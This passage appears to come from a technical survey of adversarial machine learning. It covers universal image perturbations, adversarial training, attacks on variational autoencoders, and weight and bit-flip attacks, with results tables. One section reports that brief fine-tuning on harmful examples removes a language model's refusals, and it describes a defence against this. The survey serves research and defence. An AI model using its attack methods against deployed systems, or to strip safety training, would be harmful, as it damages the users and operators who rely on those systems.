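Computing the average gradient over all inputs at every step is slow for a large dataset, so attackers use a small random batch each time. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) does this and also caps each image's loss at a fixed value, to avoid perturbations like attack A in the three-input example, which raise one loss enormously and leave the other answers correct. Once an image's loss reaches the cap, the attacker can gain only by raising the loss on other images.

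The best-known attack of this kind, from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), builds a single perturbation by going through a set of images one at a time instead of maximizing the average loss. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's predicted class, the attack computes the smallest addition that would change it, adds this to the perturbation, and projects the result back into the budget. It stops once the perturbation changes the predicted class of a chosen share of the images.

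"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports an experiment on six classifiers, with one perturbation computed for each from 10,000 images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With an L∞ budget of 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, adding the perturbation to 50,000 other photographs changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the answers, depending on the classifier. These are not error rates, because they include photographs that the classifier had already got wrong. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of one classifier's answers.

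Perturbations made for one network also worked to some extent on others. One perturbation changed at least 53% of the answers of each of the other five classifiers. An attacker could therefore do damage without knowing the network's parameters, although less than with full access.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient ascent for the inner part of their training formula. For each batch of training images, they searched for the perturbations that most increased the current network's loss, then adjusted the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 they ran seven search steps per batch, so each adjustment required about eight gradient computations instead of one.

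This procedure treats the worst perturbation as fixed while adjusting the parameters, but changing the parameters also changes the worst perturbation, so the adjustment might not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justify the procedure with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. For smooth functions, it implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right one for reducing the maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks aren't smooth everywhere and the search finds only an approximate maximum. In their experiments, however, the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training. Huang and colleagues had trained networks on a similar objective two years earlier, using the one-step solutions.

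A network trained with a weak search for the worst change may still fail against a stronger one. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step perturbations with a large budget, the networks learned to handle those perturbations but remained vulnerable to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reduced a network's error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on FGSM examples, but they also measured the improvement with FGSM, so it is unclear how well the network would have resisted a stronger attack.

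The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Even their large CIFAR-10 network classified only 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training.

### How accurate defended classifiers remain

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust classifier for each dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

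| Images | Budget | Best ordinary classifier, clean images | Most robust classifier, clean images | Most robust classifier, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, the best defended classifier on the leaderboard still fails on about a quarter of the images, under perturbations that are hard to see. Its accuracy of about 75% is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, especially as AutoAttack is a stronger test than their 20 steps of PGD. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so more robust classifiers may exist that nobody has submitted.

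These figures apply only to the budget in each row. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images each, using several norms. The two that did best under the usual L∞ budget both kept 67.8% accuracy. Under an L1 budget of 12, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot, AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 10.3% and 11.3%. They had been trained against faint changes spread over the whole image, which gave them little protection against large changes to a few pixels.

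Perfect accuracy under attack may not be achievable on CIFAR-10, because some perturbations also confuse people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small test with the 2,629 images that a strong defended classifier got wrong under attack. People did much worse on the perturbed versions than on the clean ones. If they got all the remaining images right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%, but that assumption is generous, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The perturbation may have hidden what some of these images show, so it would be unfair to count the classifier's errors on them as failures of robustness.

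## What does the attack do to an autoencoder?

A successful attack on an autoencoder makes it rebuild the wrong picture from an image that has changed only a little. The reconstruction may be blurred, or it may show a different digit or person.

Most of this research is about VAEs, which work in three steps. The encoder turns an image x into two lists of numbers, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The VAE then draws a random code:

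z = μ(x) + η · σ(x)

Here η is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The decoder g turns the code into a picture, g(z). Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalizes the encoder when its distribution of codes differs from the standard normal. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a constant β, so an ordinary VAE has β = 1.

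In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) found that each gain for the attacker required a roughly proportional increase in the perturbation. They had hoped to find a point where a slightly larger perturbation would suddenly change the reconstruction, even though a VAE has no class boundary to cross. When they attacked classifiers for comparison, the class scores also changed roughly in proportion to the perturbation. The change in a classifier looks sudden only after the network converts its scores to probabilities.

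### Early attacks aimed for a chosen picture

Tabacof and colleagues wanted the autoencoder to reconstruct a particular target image t. They first tried to bring the output close to t directly, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then tried to match the codes instead:

minimize (distance between the codes of x + δ and t) + C‖δ‖

The constant C sets how strongly the attack penalizes large perturbations, so there is no fixed limit on their size. The experiments used 100 values of C on each of 25 pairs of images. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and getting very close to the target required heavily distorting the input.

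*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how someone might use such an attack. Two people save bandwidth by sending each other only the codes of their pictures. An attacker shows the sender what looks like a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the picture's code into a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

Kos and colleagues compared attacks on the code with attacks on the output, trying to turn other digits into a 0. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros after the code attack and only about 5 after the output attack. On MNIST the two worked about equally well, and on photographs of faces the output attack did slightly better. So the output attack, which failed for Tabacof and colleagues, can work on some autoencoders and datasets.

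Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, which pushed the code as far as possible from the original code. It usually failed to produce a reasonable image. They had penalized large perturbations but set no limit on their size, so the distance between the codes could always grow.

*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) concluded that no attack could reproduce the target convincingly without visibly distorting the input. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) contradicted this conclusion with attacks on NVAE, a much larger VAE with many layers of codes, trained on faces. In one version of the attack, the perturbed inputs scored 0.97 against the originals on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, but their reconstructions scored only 0.25 against the clean reconstructions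 and 0.65 against those of the targets. The attack copied broad features from the targets, such as hairstyle, smile and the direction of the face.

### The maximum-damage objective

Camuto and colleagues dropped the target image and maximized the distance that the reconstruction moves:

maximize ‖g(μ(x + δ) + η · σ(x + δ)) − g(μ(x))‖₂ over δ

The first part is the reconstruction of the perturbed image. The perturbation can change both the mean and the standard deviation of the code, and η adds the encoder's usual random noise. The second part, g(μ(x)), is the reconstruction of the clean image without noise. Because only the first part contains noise, the distance is usually above zero even when δ is zero. The formula doesn't specify whether the attacker should fix η, redraw it at every step or average over many draws.

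Camuto and colleagues describe the attack slightly differently in their prose, as maximizing the distance between the reconstruction and the original image x. The two versions nearly agree if the VAE reconstructs clean images accurately, but otherwise they can lead to different perturbations. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and its clean reconstruction is 0.7. One perturbation moves the reconstruction to 0.9 and another moves it to 0.4. According to the formula, the second does more damage, because it moves the output by 0.3 instead of 0.2. But it also brings the output closer to the original value, so according to the prose description it improves the picture.

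### r-robustness and the safety margin

Camuto and colleagues also needed a definition of robustness that allows small changes in the output, so they call a network r-robust to a perturbation if its output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the clean output. For a VAE, they measure this distance from g(μ(x)).

The margin R is the size up to which every perturbation meets this requirement. Camuto and colleagues proved a lower bound for it:

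R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖, plus terms that vanish for small perturbations

Here σ_min is the smallest entry of σ(x), and p is the probability that the reconstruction of the unperturbed image falls within r. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each entry of the mean code changes with each pixel, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

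The proof assumes the worst possible decoder. Suppose that 90% of the random codes for a clean image give acceptable reconstructions. With the worst decoder, the acceptable codes end at a flat boundary in the direction where the code has the least noise, and the mean code is 1.28 · σ_min from that boundary. If a perturbation pushes the mean onto the boundary, half of the random codes fall on the wrong side and r-robustness fails. A small perturbation δ can move the mean by at most about ‖J‖ · ‖δ‖₂, so its size must be at least about 1.28 · σ_min/‖J‖ to reach the boundary. With σ_min = 0.1 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the safe distance is about 0.26.

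The margin therefore grows with the encoder's noise and shrinks as the encoder becomes more sensitive to its input. Noise helps because a VAE that reconstructs an image well despite very noisy codes must have a decoder that gives similar images over a wide range of codes. Too much noise spoils even the clean reconstructions, so p falls, and the bound is zero once p reaches 50%.

The bound relies on a linear approximation of the encoder, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for large perturbations. It also assumes that the perturbation changes the mean of the code but not its standard deviation. Barrett and colleagues later worked on VAEs with certified robustness.

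### Experiments on small images

Camuto and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). They attacked 25 images per VAE with perturbations of L2 norm up to 10, letting each perturbation act through the code's mean, its standard deviation or both. Most of the damage came through the mean, which supports the assumption in the theorem.

A norm limit of 10 allows large perturbations. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could change every pixel by 0.36. The targeted code attack of Kos and colleagues used perturbations with an average norm of about 3 on MNIST images.

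Camuto and colleagues then estimated the true margin for five networks and 25 images, and found that it rose almost linearly with the theoretical bound. Attacks also did less damage where the estimated margin was larger. This second result is less informative than it sounds, because they used the maximum-damage attack to estimate the margin.

To test the effect of noise, the researchers trained MNIST networks with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to σ(x). The networks trained with more noise had larger margins and were more robust to random noise in the input. This is probably the best evidence for the theorem, because they varied the noise directly.

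Camuto and colleagues also compared β-VAEs with β = 0.1, 1 and 10. As β rose, the attacked reconstructions looked better and the margins grew across the whole MNIST dataset. They explain this by the two quantities in the bound. A higher β pushes the distribution of codes towards the standard normal, which raises σ(x), and it should also make the encoder less sensitive. In the main text, they report that the Jacobian shrank as β rose. In the appendix captions, they write that it grew, including for MNIST, but this may be a slip, since they present the increase as support for the same argument.

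Kuzina and colleagues found less protection from a high β. They trained VAEs on Fashion-MNIST with β up to 10 and attacked 50 images six times each. The codes moved less when β was high, but the attacks still badly damaged the reconstructions. They measured the distance between codes relative to the encoder's noise, so more noise lowers that figure even if the mean moves just as far. The two groups used different attacks and measures of damage, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

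Khan and Storkey (2022) note in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* that a high β also makes reconstructions too smooth. In the extreme case, a VAE that produced the same grey picture for every input would be useless, but it would show no damage by Camuto and colleagues' formula.

### Moving the code instead of the picture

Many researchers attack the encoder alone by maximizing the distance between the clean and perturbed codes, which they also call latent representations:

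maximize (distance between the codes of x + δ and x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Attackers who target the code expect a large change in it to cause a large change in the picture. Attacking the code saves a lot of computation because the search never runs the decoder. In the targeted experiments of Kos and colleagues, making 1,000 perturbed MNIST images took 236 seconds with the code attack and 734 seconds with the output attack.

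Khan and Storkey derived the perturbation δ that moves the code furthest within a small L2 budget. Under a linear approximation, the squared distance the code moves is δᵀGδ, where the matrix G combines the Jacobians of μ and σ. This distance is largest when δ points along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue, the direction the encoder stretches most. A single step in this direction left the input looking unchanged but clearly altered the reconstruction.

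The code attack can miss the worst perturbation because the decoder may be much more sensitive to some parts of the code than to others. Suppose the code has two entries, and the decoder's output changes by 1 per unit change in the first and by 5 per unit change in the second. If the attacker can move either the first entry by 2 or the second by 1, the code attack moves the first and changes the output by 2, although moving the second would have changed it by 5. Khan and Storkey also give a version of G that weights each direction in the code by its effect on the decoder, which corrects for this when perturbations are small.

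How much the choice matters depends on the network. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues scored resistance to targeted attacks from 0 to 100, averaged over three datasets:

| Network | Attack on the code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

DRAW is a VAE that builds its picture over several steps, using attention to work on one part at a time. It would look almost immune if tested only with the code attack, but the output attack was about as effective on the version without attention as on a plain VAE. On the two simpler networks, the code attack was slightly more effective than the output attack. These attacks were targeted, but an untargeted code attack could well have the same difficulty with DRAW.

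Distances between codes are also hard to compare across networks, because each network scales its codes differently. It therefore makes sense to search for an attack using code distance, then report the damage to the picture. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022), for example, maximizes a distance between codes but evaluates the attack by how similar the reconstructions are.

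### Does the attack harm some groups more than others?

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used the code attack in their 2024 comparison of demographic groups. They worked with CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled by gender and as "young" or "old". Young women are the largest of the four groups and old women the smallest. The researchers trained β-VAEs with β = 1, 5 and 10, took 60 random training images from each group, and computed a separate perturbation for each image.

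With β = 1, the reconstructions of old men and women moved further than those of young men and women. Old women had the highest median damage. Group size in the training data doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the attack damaged reconstructions of women more than those of men overall, even though the dataset has more women.

All four groups suffered less damage with β = 5, but old women remained the worst affected. With β = 10, the damage was about as bad as with β = 1. Camuto and colleagues, however, saw steady improvement up to β = 10 on much simpler images, so there may be no single best value of β.

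The researchers also noticed that some attacked pictures of old people came out looking like young people. To measure this, they gave the reconstructions to a separate classifier that judges age. The table shows how often it was right:

| Group | β = 1, clean | β = 1, attacked | β = 5, clean | β = 5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 66.7% | 45.0% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Old men | 96.7% | 80.0% | 100% | 96.7% |
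| Young women | 90.0% | 61.7% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Old women | 88.3% | 71.7% | 90.0% | 76.7% |

With β = 5, the attack lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for old women and by at most 3.3 for any other group. But 13.3 points is only eight of the 60 pictures, and with β = 1 accuracy fell most for young women. A gender classifier was least accurate on old women both before and after the attack with β = 5, but its accuracy fell most on old men, from 98.3% to 81.7%.

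Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that the attack moves the codes of rarer groups into regions where most neighbouring codes belong to larger groups. They show examples in which the code of an old woman's picture ended up among those of young women. The explanation is plausible, but they chose the examples because the reconstructions had changed group, so it is unclear how common the effect is. The code attack may also find the worst perturbation more reliably for some groups than others, which would distort the comparison.

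The attack moved the reconstructions from the VAE with β = 10 about as far as those from the VAE with β = 1, but the gender classifier labeled 86% of them correctly on average, compared with 68% for β = 1 and 84% for β = 5. The attack apparently changed much of each image without changing the features that show a person's gender. The age classifier gave a similar result.

### Larger autoencoders

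In 2025, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested a stronger attack on larger autoencoders. Their earlier attack multiplied the distance between codes by the distance between outputs. The new one replaces the code distance with the sum of how far the values in every layer move, so the intermediate layers can still guide the search when the gradient from the output has almost vanished.

The researchers looked for a single perturbation that works on many images and measured the average damage on 2,000 of them. On NVAE, the new attack did 38% to 57% more damage than the older ones. On DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder, it did 14% to 16% more. It made little difference on a β-VAE or on a masked autoencoder, which is trained to fill in missing parts of images. For NVAE and DiffAE, the researchers compared the new attack only with code attacks, because running these decoders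 at every step takes so much computation. An output attack might have narrowed the gap.

The new attack's advantage was greater against a defence that adjusts the code before decoding. On NVAE it did up to 102% more damage than the best older attack, and on the β-VAE up to 78% more. The defence mostly stopped the older attacks, so testing with those alone would have made it look more effective than it was.

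Other researchers have begun to train large VAEs to resist these attacks. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes fine-tuning the VAE inside Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on 100,000 images perturbed by ten steps of projected gradient ascent with an L∞ budget of 8/255. One of its tests uses perturbations from PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, tools people apply to their own pictures to stop others from editing them with AI. A VAE that resists these perturbations would also make it easier to edit those pictures without permission.

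## How much harm can small changes to the weights do?

An attacker who changes a network's parameters affects its answers to every input. Most parameters are weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies the values passing through it. In 2020, Sun and colleagues found that changing each weight by a thousandth could ruin an image classifier. Their networks are small by today's standards, but recent experiments on language models suggest that small changes can badly damage them too.

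### The largest rise in loss

With L(θ) as the average loss over a dataset, the problem that Sun and colleagues pose is:

maximize L(θ + a) − L(θ) over all a with ‖a‖ = ε and at most n non-zero entries

Here θ can stand for all the parameters or for one group, such as a single layer, so we can use the same formula to compare different parts of a network.

The straight-line approximation used for inputs also works here, with the gradient taken with respect to the parameters. The attacker should change the n parameters whose gradient entries are largest in absolute value. Let h be the gradient with the other entries set to zero. The solutions are the same as for inputs, with h in place of the gradient: a = ε · sign(h) for an L∞ budget and a = ε · h/‖h‖₂ for an L2 budget.

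Suppose the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5, −4) and the attacker may change two parameters. Then h is (3, 0, 0, −4). With ε = 0.1, the L∞ solution is (0.1, 0, 0, −0.1), which raises the loss by about 0.7. The L2 solution is (0.06, 0, 0, −0.08), which raises it by about 0.5.

Sun and colleagues prove that this solution is close to the true worst case when the budget is small. The proof requires that, near θ, the loss is convex (it curves upwards in every direction) and its gradient changes at a limited rate M. The gradient's length G at θ must also be above zero. For an L2 budget with no limit on the number of parameters, the proof gives:

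(largest possible rise) / (rise from the gradient solution) ≤ 1 + Mε/(2G)

With M = 10, G = 1 and ε = 0.01, the true worst case is at most 5% worse than the one found.

This guarantee probably doesn't cover most real attacks. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex, and if training ended exactly at a minimum, G would be zero and the gradient would give no direction. For an L∞ budget, the possible error also grows with the number of parameters. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

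### Chosen and random changes

For comparison, Sun and colleagues put random numbers in place of the gradient and applied the same formula, so that both perturbations had the same size. They tested five networks:

- two copies of ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10
- a Transformer that translates German into English, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100
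- a parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence, scored by the percentage of words it links to the right word
- a small language model, scored by the logarithm of its perplexity, where higher is worse

In the table, the budget is the most that any weight could change, and "same" means within 0.1 of the clean score.

| Task | Clean | 0.001, random | 0.001, chosen | 0.01, random | 0.01, chosen |
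|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.5% | same | 22.2% | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | same | 36.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |
| Translation | 35.33 | same | 33.62 | 34.82 | 0.17 |
| Parsing | 87.3% | same | 80.6% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| Language modelling | 4.25 | same | same | same | 4.52 |

At 0.01, the chosen perturbation reduced both image classifiers to chance level. Random perturbations also seriously damaged some networks, but they had to be roughly ten times larger to match the damage from chosen ones.

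The language model tolerated larger perturbations than the other models. At a budget of 0.1, though, the chosen perturbation raised its perplexity from 70 to about 570,000, while the random one raised it only to 84. The model had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so giving every word the same probability would have produced a perplexity of 10,000. The damaged model did much worse than that because it gave the right words extremely low probabilities.

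For the ImageNet result, Sun and colleagues computed the gradient from the same validation images on which they measured accuracy, so the attack may have been partly fitted to those images. They used training data for the other gradients, and the CIFAR-10 classifier still collapsed.

The attacker doesn't need to change every weight. Changing 100 well-chosen weights by 1 each reduced the ImageNet classifier to 0.1% accuracy and the translator to a BLEU score of zero, while changing 100 random weights had almost no effect. A change of 1 is large for a single weight, but flipping one stored bit can cause it. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much more robust and still had 44.8% accuracy after 10 to 100 chosen weights were changed.

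Trying many random perturbations and keeping the worst would not have helped much. Sun and colleagues tried 10,000 on the language model with an L2 budget of 0.0005, and 99.5% changed the loss by less than 0.00007. The straight-line approximation predicts a rise of 0.044 for the gradient direction, over 600 times that bound.

### Which layers are most fragile

Sun and colleagues compared types of layer by letting the attacker change only ten parameters in each. Normalization layers, which rescale and shift the values passing between other layers, were the most fragile in both ResNet-34 and the Transformer. Each of their few parameters affects many values, so a small change can disrupt all the later layers. Convolution layers were more fragile than fully connected ones, perhaps because a convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image.

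Embedding layers, which store a list of numbers for each word, were fairly robust. This may be due to the limit of ten changes, which can affect at most ten words, rather than to the layer itself. Attention layers were also fairly robust, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

A layer's position also matters, but its effect differs between networks. In the Transformer's decoder, which writes the translation, the last of the six layers was the most fragile. Changing 100 parameters in that layer with an L2 budget of 2 lowered BLEU to 1.97, while the same attack on any other decoder layer left it at 31 or higher. The encoder, which reads the German sentence, showed no clear trend.

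For ResNet-34, Sun and colleagues write in the main text that lower layers are less robust, but they write the opposite in two appendix captions. In their measurements, the last of the four layer groups was the most robust, and the order of the other three depended on the dataset and the budget.

### Taking several steps

The gradient solution takes a single step, so it has the same weakness as the one-step attack on inputs. *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) adapts projected gradient ascent to parameters. Each step uses a new small batch of data, and the projection also sets all but the *n* largest entries of *a* to zero. The search usually ends after one pass through the data.

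This table compares the two methods at equal budgets, with no limit on the number of changed weights. The detection task is to find objects in photographs, scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Budget | Clean | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.1 | 94.5% | 82.8% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.00005 | 94.5% | 81.0% | 62.6% |
| English–Vietnamese translation | L∞, 0.0005 | 30.64 | 30.03 | 6.66 |
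| Object detection | L∞, 0.0001 | 74.9 | 52.0 | 43.6 |
| Object detection | L∞, 0.00005 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 72.3 |

With only a one-step search, the budget would have looked harmless to the translator. On CIFAR-10, a many-step search that changed each weight by at most 0.00005 did far more damage than random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, a hundred times larger. Accuracy under that noise was 92.5%. In the last row, however, one step did more damage than many, so the longer search clearly missed the worst perturbation there. It may have missed it in the other rows too.

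### Keeping accuracy but removing robustness

A network that suddenly fails on everything is easy to notice. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, describe a change to the parameters that leaves accuracy on clean inputs almost the same but makes the network easy to fool with perturbed inputs. Their objective is:

maximize (clean accuracy) / (accuracy under input attack) over all parameters within the budget

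The search uses losses instead of the two accuracies. It first raises the loss on perturbed images, then lowers the loss on clean images relative to that on perturbed ones. Each evaluation therefore includes a search for the worst input perturbations.

Yu and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist input attacks. They capped each weight's change at a percentage of its size and used an L∞ budget of 8/255 for the images.

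| Change to the weights | VGG19, clean | VGG19, under attack | ResNet-56, clean | ResNet-56, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% | 83% | 49% |
| Random, up to 10% | 78% | 34% | 81% | 45.5% |
| Chosen, up to 4% | 77% | 30% | 85% | 27% |
| Chosen, up to 10% | 77% | 8% | 87% | 1% |

With weight changes of up to 10%, ResNet-56 lost almost all its robustness and became more accurate on clean images. That makes sense, because training against attacks usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and this attack more or less undoes that training. Someone who checked only the clean accuracy might think the changes had improved the network.

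Yu and colleagues also aimed the attack at a single class. With changes of up to 10%, VGG19's accuracy on that class fell to 1%, while the other classes kept 80% accuracy on clean images and 45% under attack.

They also prove that such changes exist under certain conditions. For example, if a pixel is black, with value zero, in every real image, the attacker can change the weights on that pixel without affecting the output for those images. Anyone who then brightens the pixel slightly can change the output a lot. This effect adds up over the units connected to the pixel, so in a wide enough network with one hidden layer, weight changes within any fixed L∞ limit can make at least half of the inputs vulnerable without lowering clean accuracy.

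The proof works only if there are directions in which real inputs never vary. Yu and colleagues consider this clearly true of MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is plausible for MNIST, where pixels at the edge are always black, but CIFAR-10 has far more photographs than pixel values per photograph, so they may well vary in every direction. A related theorem for deep networks replaces width with depth. In the experiments, extra layers made VGG19 easier to attack, but extra width made little difference.

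### Training weights to tolerate change

The same maximization can help to train networks whose weights tolerate small changes. At each training step, Sun and colleagues compute the one-step worst perturbation â and then adjust θ to lower a mixture of two losses:

(1 − α) · L(θ) + α · L(θ + â)

For a small budget, this is nearly the same as penalising large gradients, so training favours flat regions, where moving the weights changes the loss little. Many researchers expect networks from flat regions to do better on new data. In this experiment, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.3% to 96.1%, and accuracy under a one-step attack with an L2 budget of 0.2 rose from 71.4% to 87.9%.

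Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), another method from 2020, is almost the same. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the case α = 1 with an L2 budget, so training uses only the loss at the perturbed weights. Adversarial weight perturbation, also from 2020, perturbs the training inputs as well as the weights to make the network more robust to input attacks. Zhang and colleagues average the loss over the unperturbed weights and every step of a short search. With two search steps, training takes about three times as long.

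In their comparison, all three methods raised the English–Vietnamese translator's score under the multi-step attack in the table above from 6.7 to about 28. When the researchers rounded the CIFAR-10 classifier's weights to 4-bit integers, its accuracy was 84.0% with ordinary training and between 88.1% and 92.5% with the three methods.

How much a defence appears to help can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.1, Zhang and colleagues' defence raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 82.8% to 94.5%, but under the multi-step attack only from 55.1% to 55.3%. They trained with only one search step, which may explain the difference, as it did for input attacks.

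Protection was also uneven across layers. When the attacker could change only the last decoder layer of the English–Vietnamese translator, it scored 17.4 BLEU after training that defended all layers and 30.0 after training that defended only that layer.

### Do the results hold for large language models?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. Adding random noise to the weights left the scores virtually unchanged until the noise reached a certain size, beyond which the models quickly lost all these abilities. Larger models tolerated more noise.

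When Chen and colleagues instead searched for the worst change with the same L2 norm as the random noise, every model had lost all the tested abilities at the smallest distance they tried. Chosen changes therefore still do more harm than random ones in much larger networks, and models that tolerated more random noise were not visibly better protected against the worst change. The experiment doesn't show how small a harmful change can be, because they tried no smaller distances.

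These budgets are also hard to compare with those of Sun and colleagues. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 7 billion weights has an L2 norm of more than 800. An attacker with that L2 budget can concentrate the change on relatively few weights and move them much further than 0.01, which an L∞ budget of 0.01 would rule out.

It is less clear how longer training affects tolerance of random noise. Chen and colleagues found that the harmless range widened as training went on. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that noise of a fixed size raised perplexity more in models trained on more text. Both findings could be true, because a model's probabilities can get worse while its final answers stay correct. Neither result is about worst-case changes.

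Tiny changes can also have large effects if training continues afterwards. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a change of 0.00001 to the weights at a sensitive moment altered 35.7% of a model's top predictions after 200 more training steps. The overall loss stayed close to its original value, so the model was not much worse overall.

For language models, a more practical concern may be fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples for only ten steps, and it stopped refusing harmful requests. This was close to the worst case for safety, but the model's scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge hardly changed.

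*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence that simulates this kind of fine-tuning during safety training. It takes a step of fixed length in the direction that most quickly teaches the model harmful answers, then measures how much the gradient on those answers has changed. The method steers training away from weights where this change is large, because harmful fine-tuning would make fast progress from them.

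Training against the worst change to the weights doesn't always best preserve a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues compared SAM, which trains this way, with training under random noise on a 127-million-parameter model, and the model trained with noise lost less during later fine-tuning. They didn't test which would better withstand an attacker who chooses the worst change.

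## How few stored bits must change to ruin a network?

A bit-flip attack changes very few weights but can change each of them a lot, whereas the weight attacks described so far mostly spread a small change over many. Researchers have ruined language models with billions of parameters by flipping a single bit. The number of flips an attack needs depends on how the network stores its weights and how well the attacker chooses the bits.

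### What one flip does to a number

A quantized network stores most weights as 8-bit integers, along with a scale that converts them back to ordinary numbers. From left to right, the eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 50 is 00110010, because 32 + 16 + 2 = 50. With a scale of 0.01, it represents a weight of 0.50. Flipping the leftmost bit, the sign bit, adds −128 and gives −78, so the weight becomes −0.78. Flipping the last bit gives 51, so the weight becomes 0.51.

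Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128, but a small weight can change by as much as a large one. For example, flipping the sign bit of 2 gives −126.

Floating-point formats store a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction m. In the standard 16-bit format, the value is

(−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + m/1024)

The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and m = 0. In binary, e is 01110. Flipping its first bit gives 11110, or 30, so the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the sign bit instead gives −0.5, and flipping the last bit of the fraction gives about 0.5005.

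Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has more exponent bits. In BF16, the same kind of flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Numbers that large can produce invalid values later in the calculation and stop the program.

### The objective

An attacker who can flip k bits faces this problem:

maximize the average of L(f(x; θ′), y) over all θ′ that differ from θ in at most k stored bits

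Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, express the limit as a Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ. Galil and colleagues also want k, the number of flips, to be small. They evidently mean that the attacker wants as much damage as possible from only a few flips, but they write the goal as minimizing over k the largest loss that k flips can cause. Taken literally, this would favour flipping nothing, since that keeps the loss lowest.

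They measure damage by the relative reduction in accuracy:

AR(k) = (accuracy before − accuracy after k flips) / accuracy before

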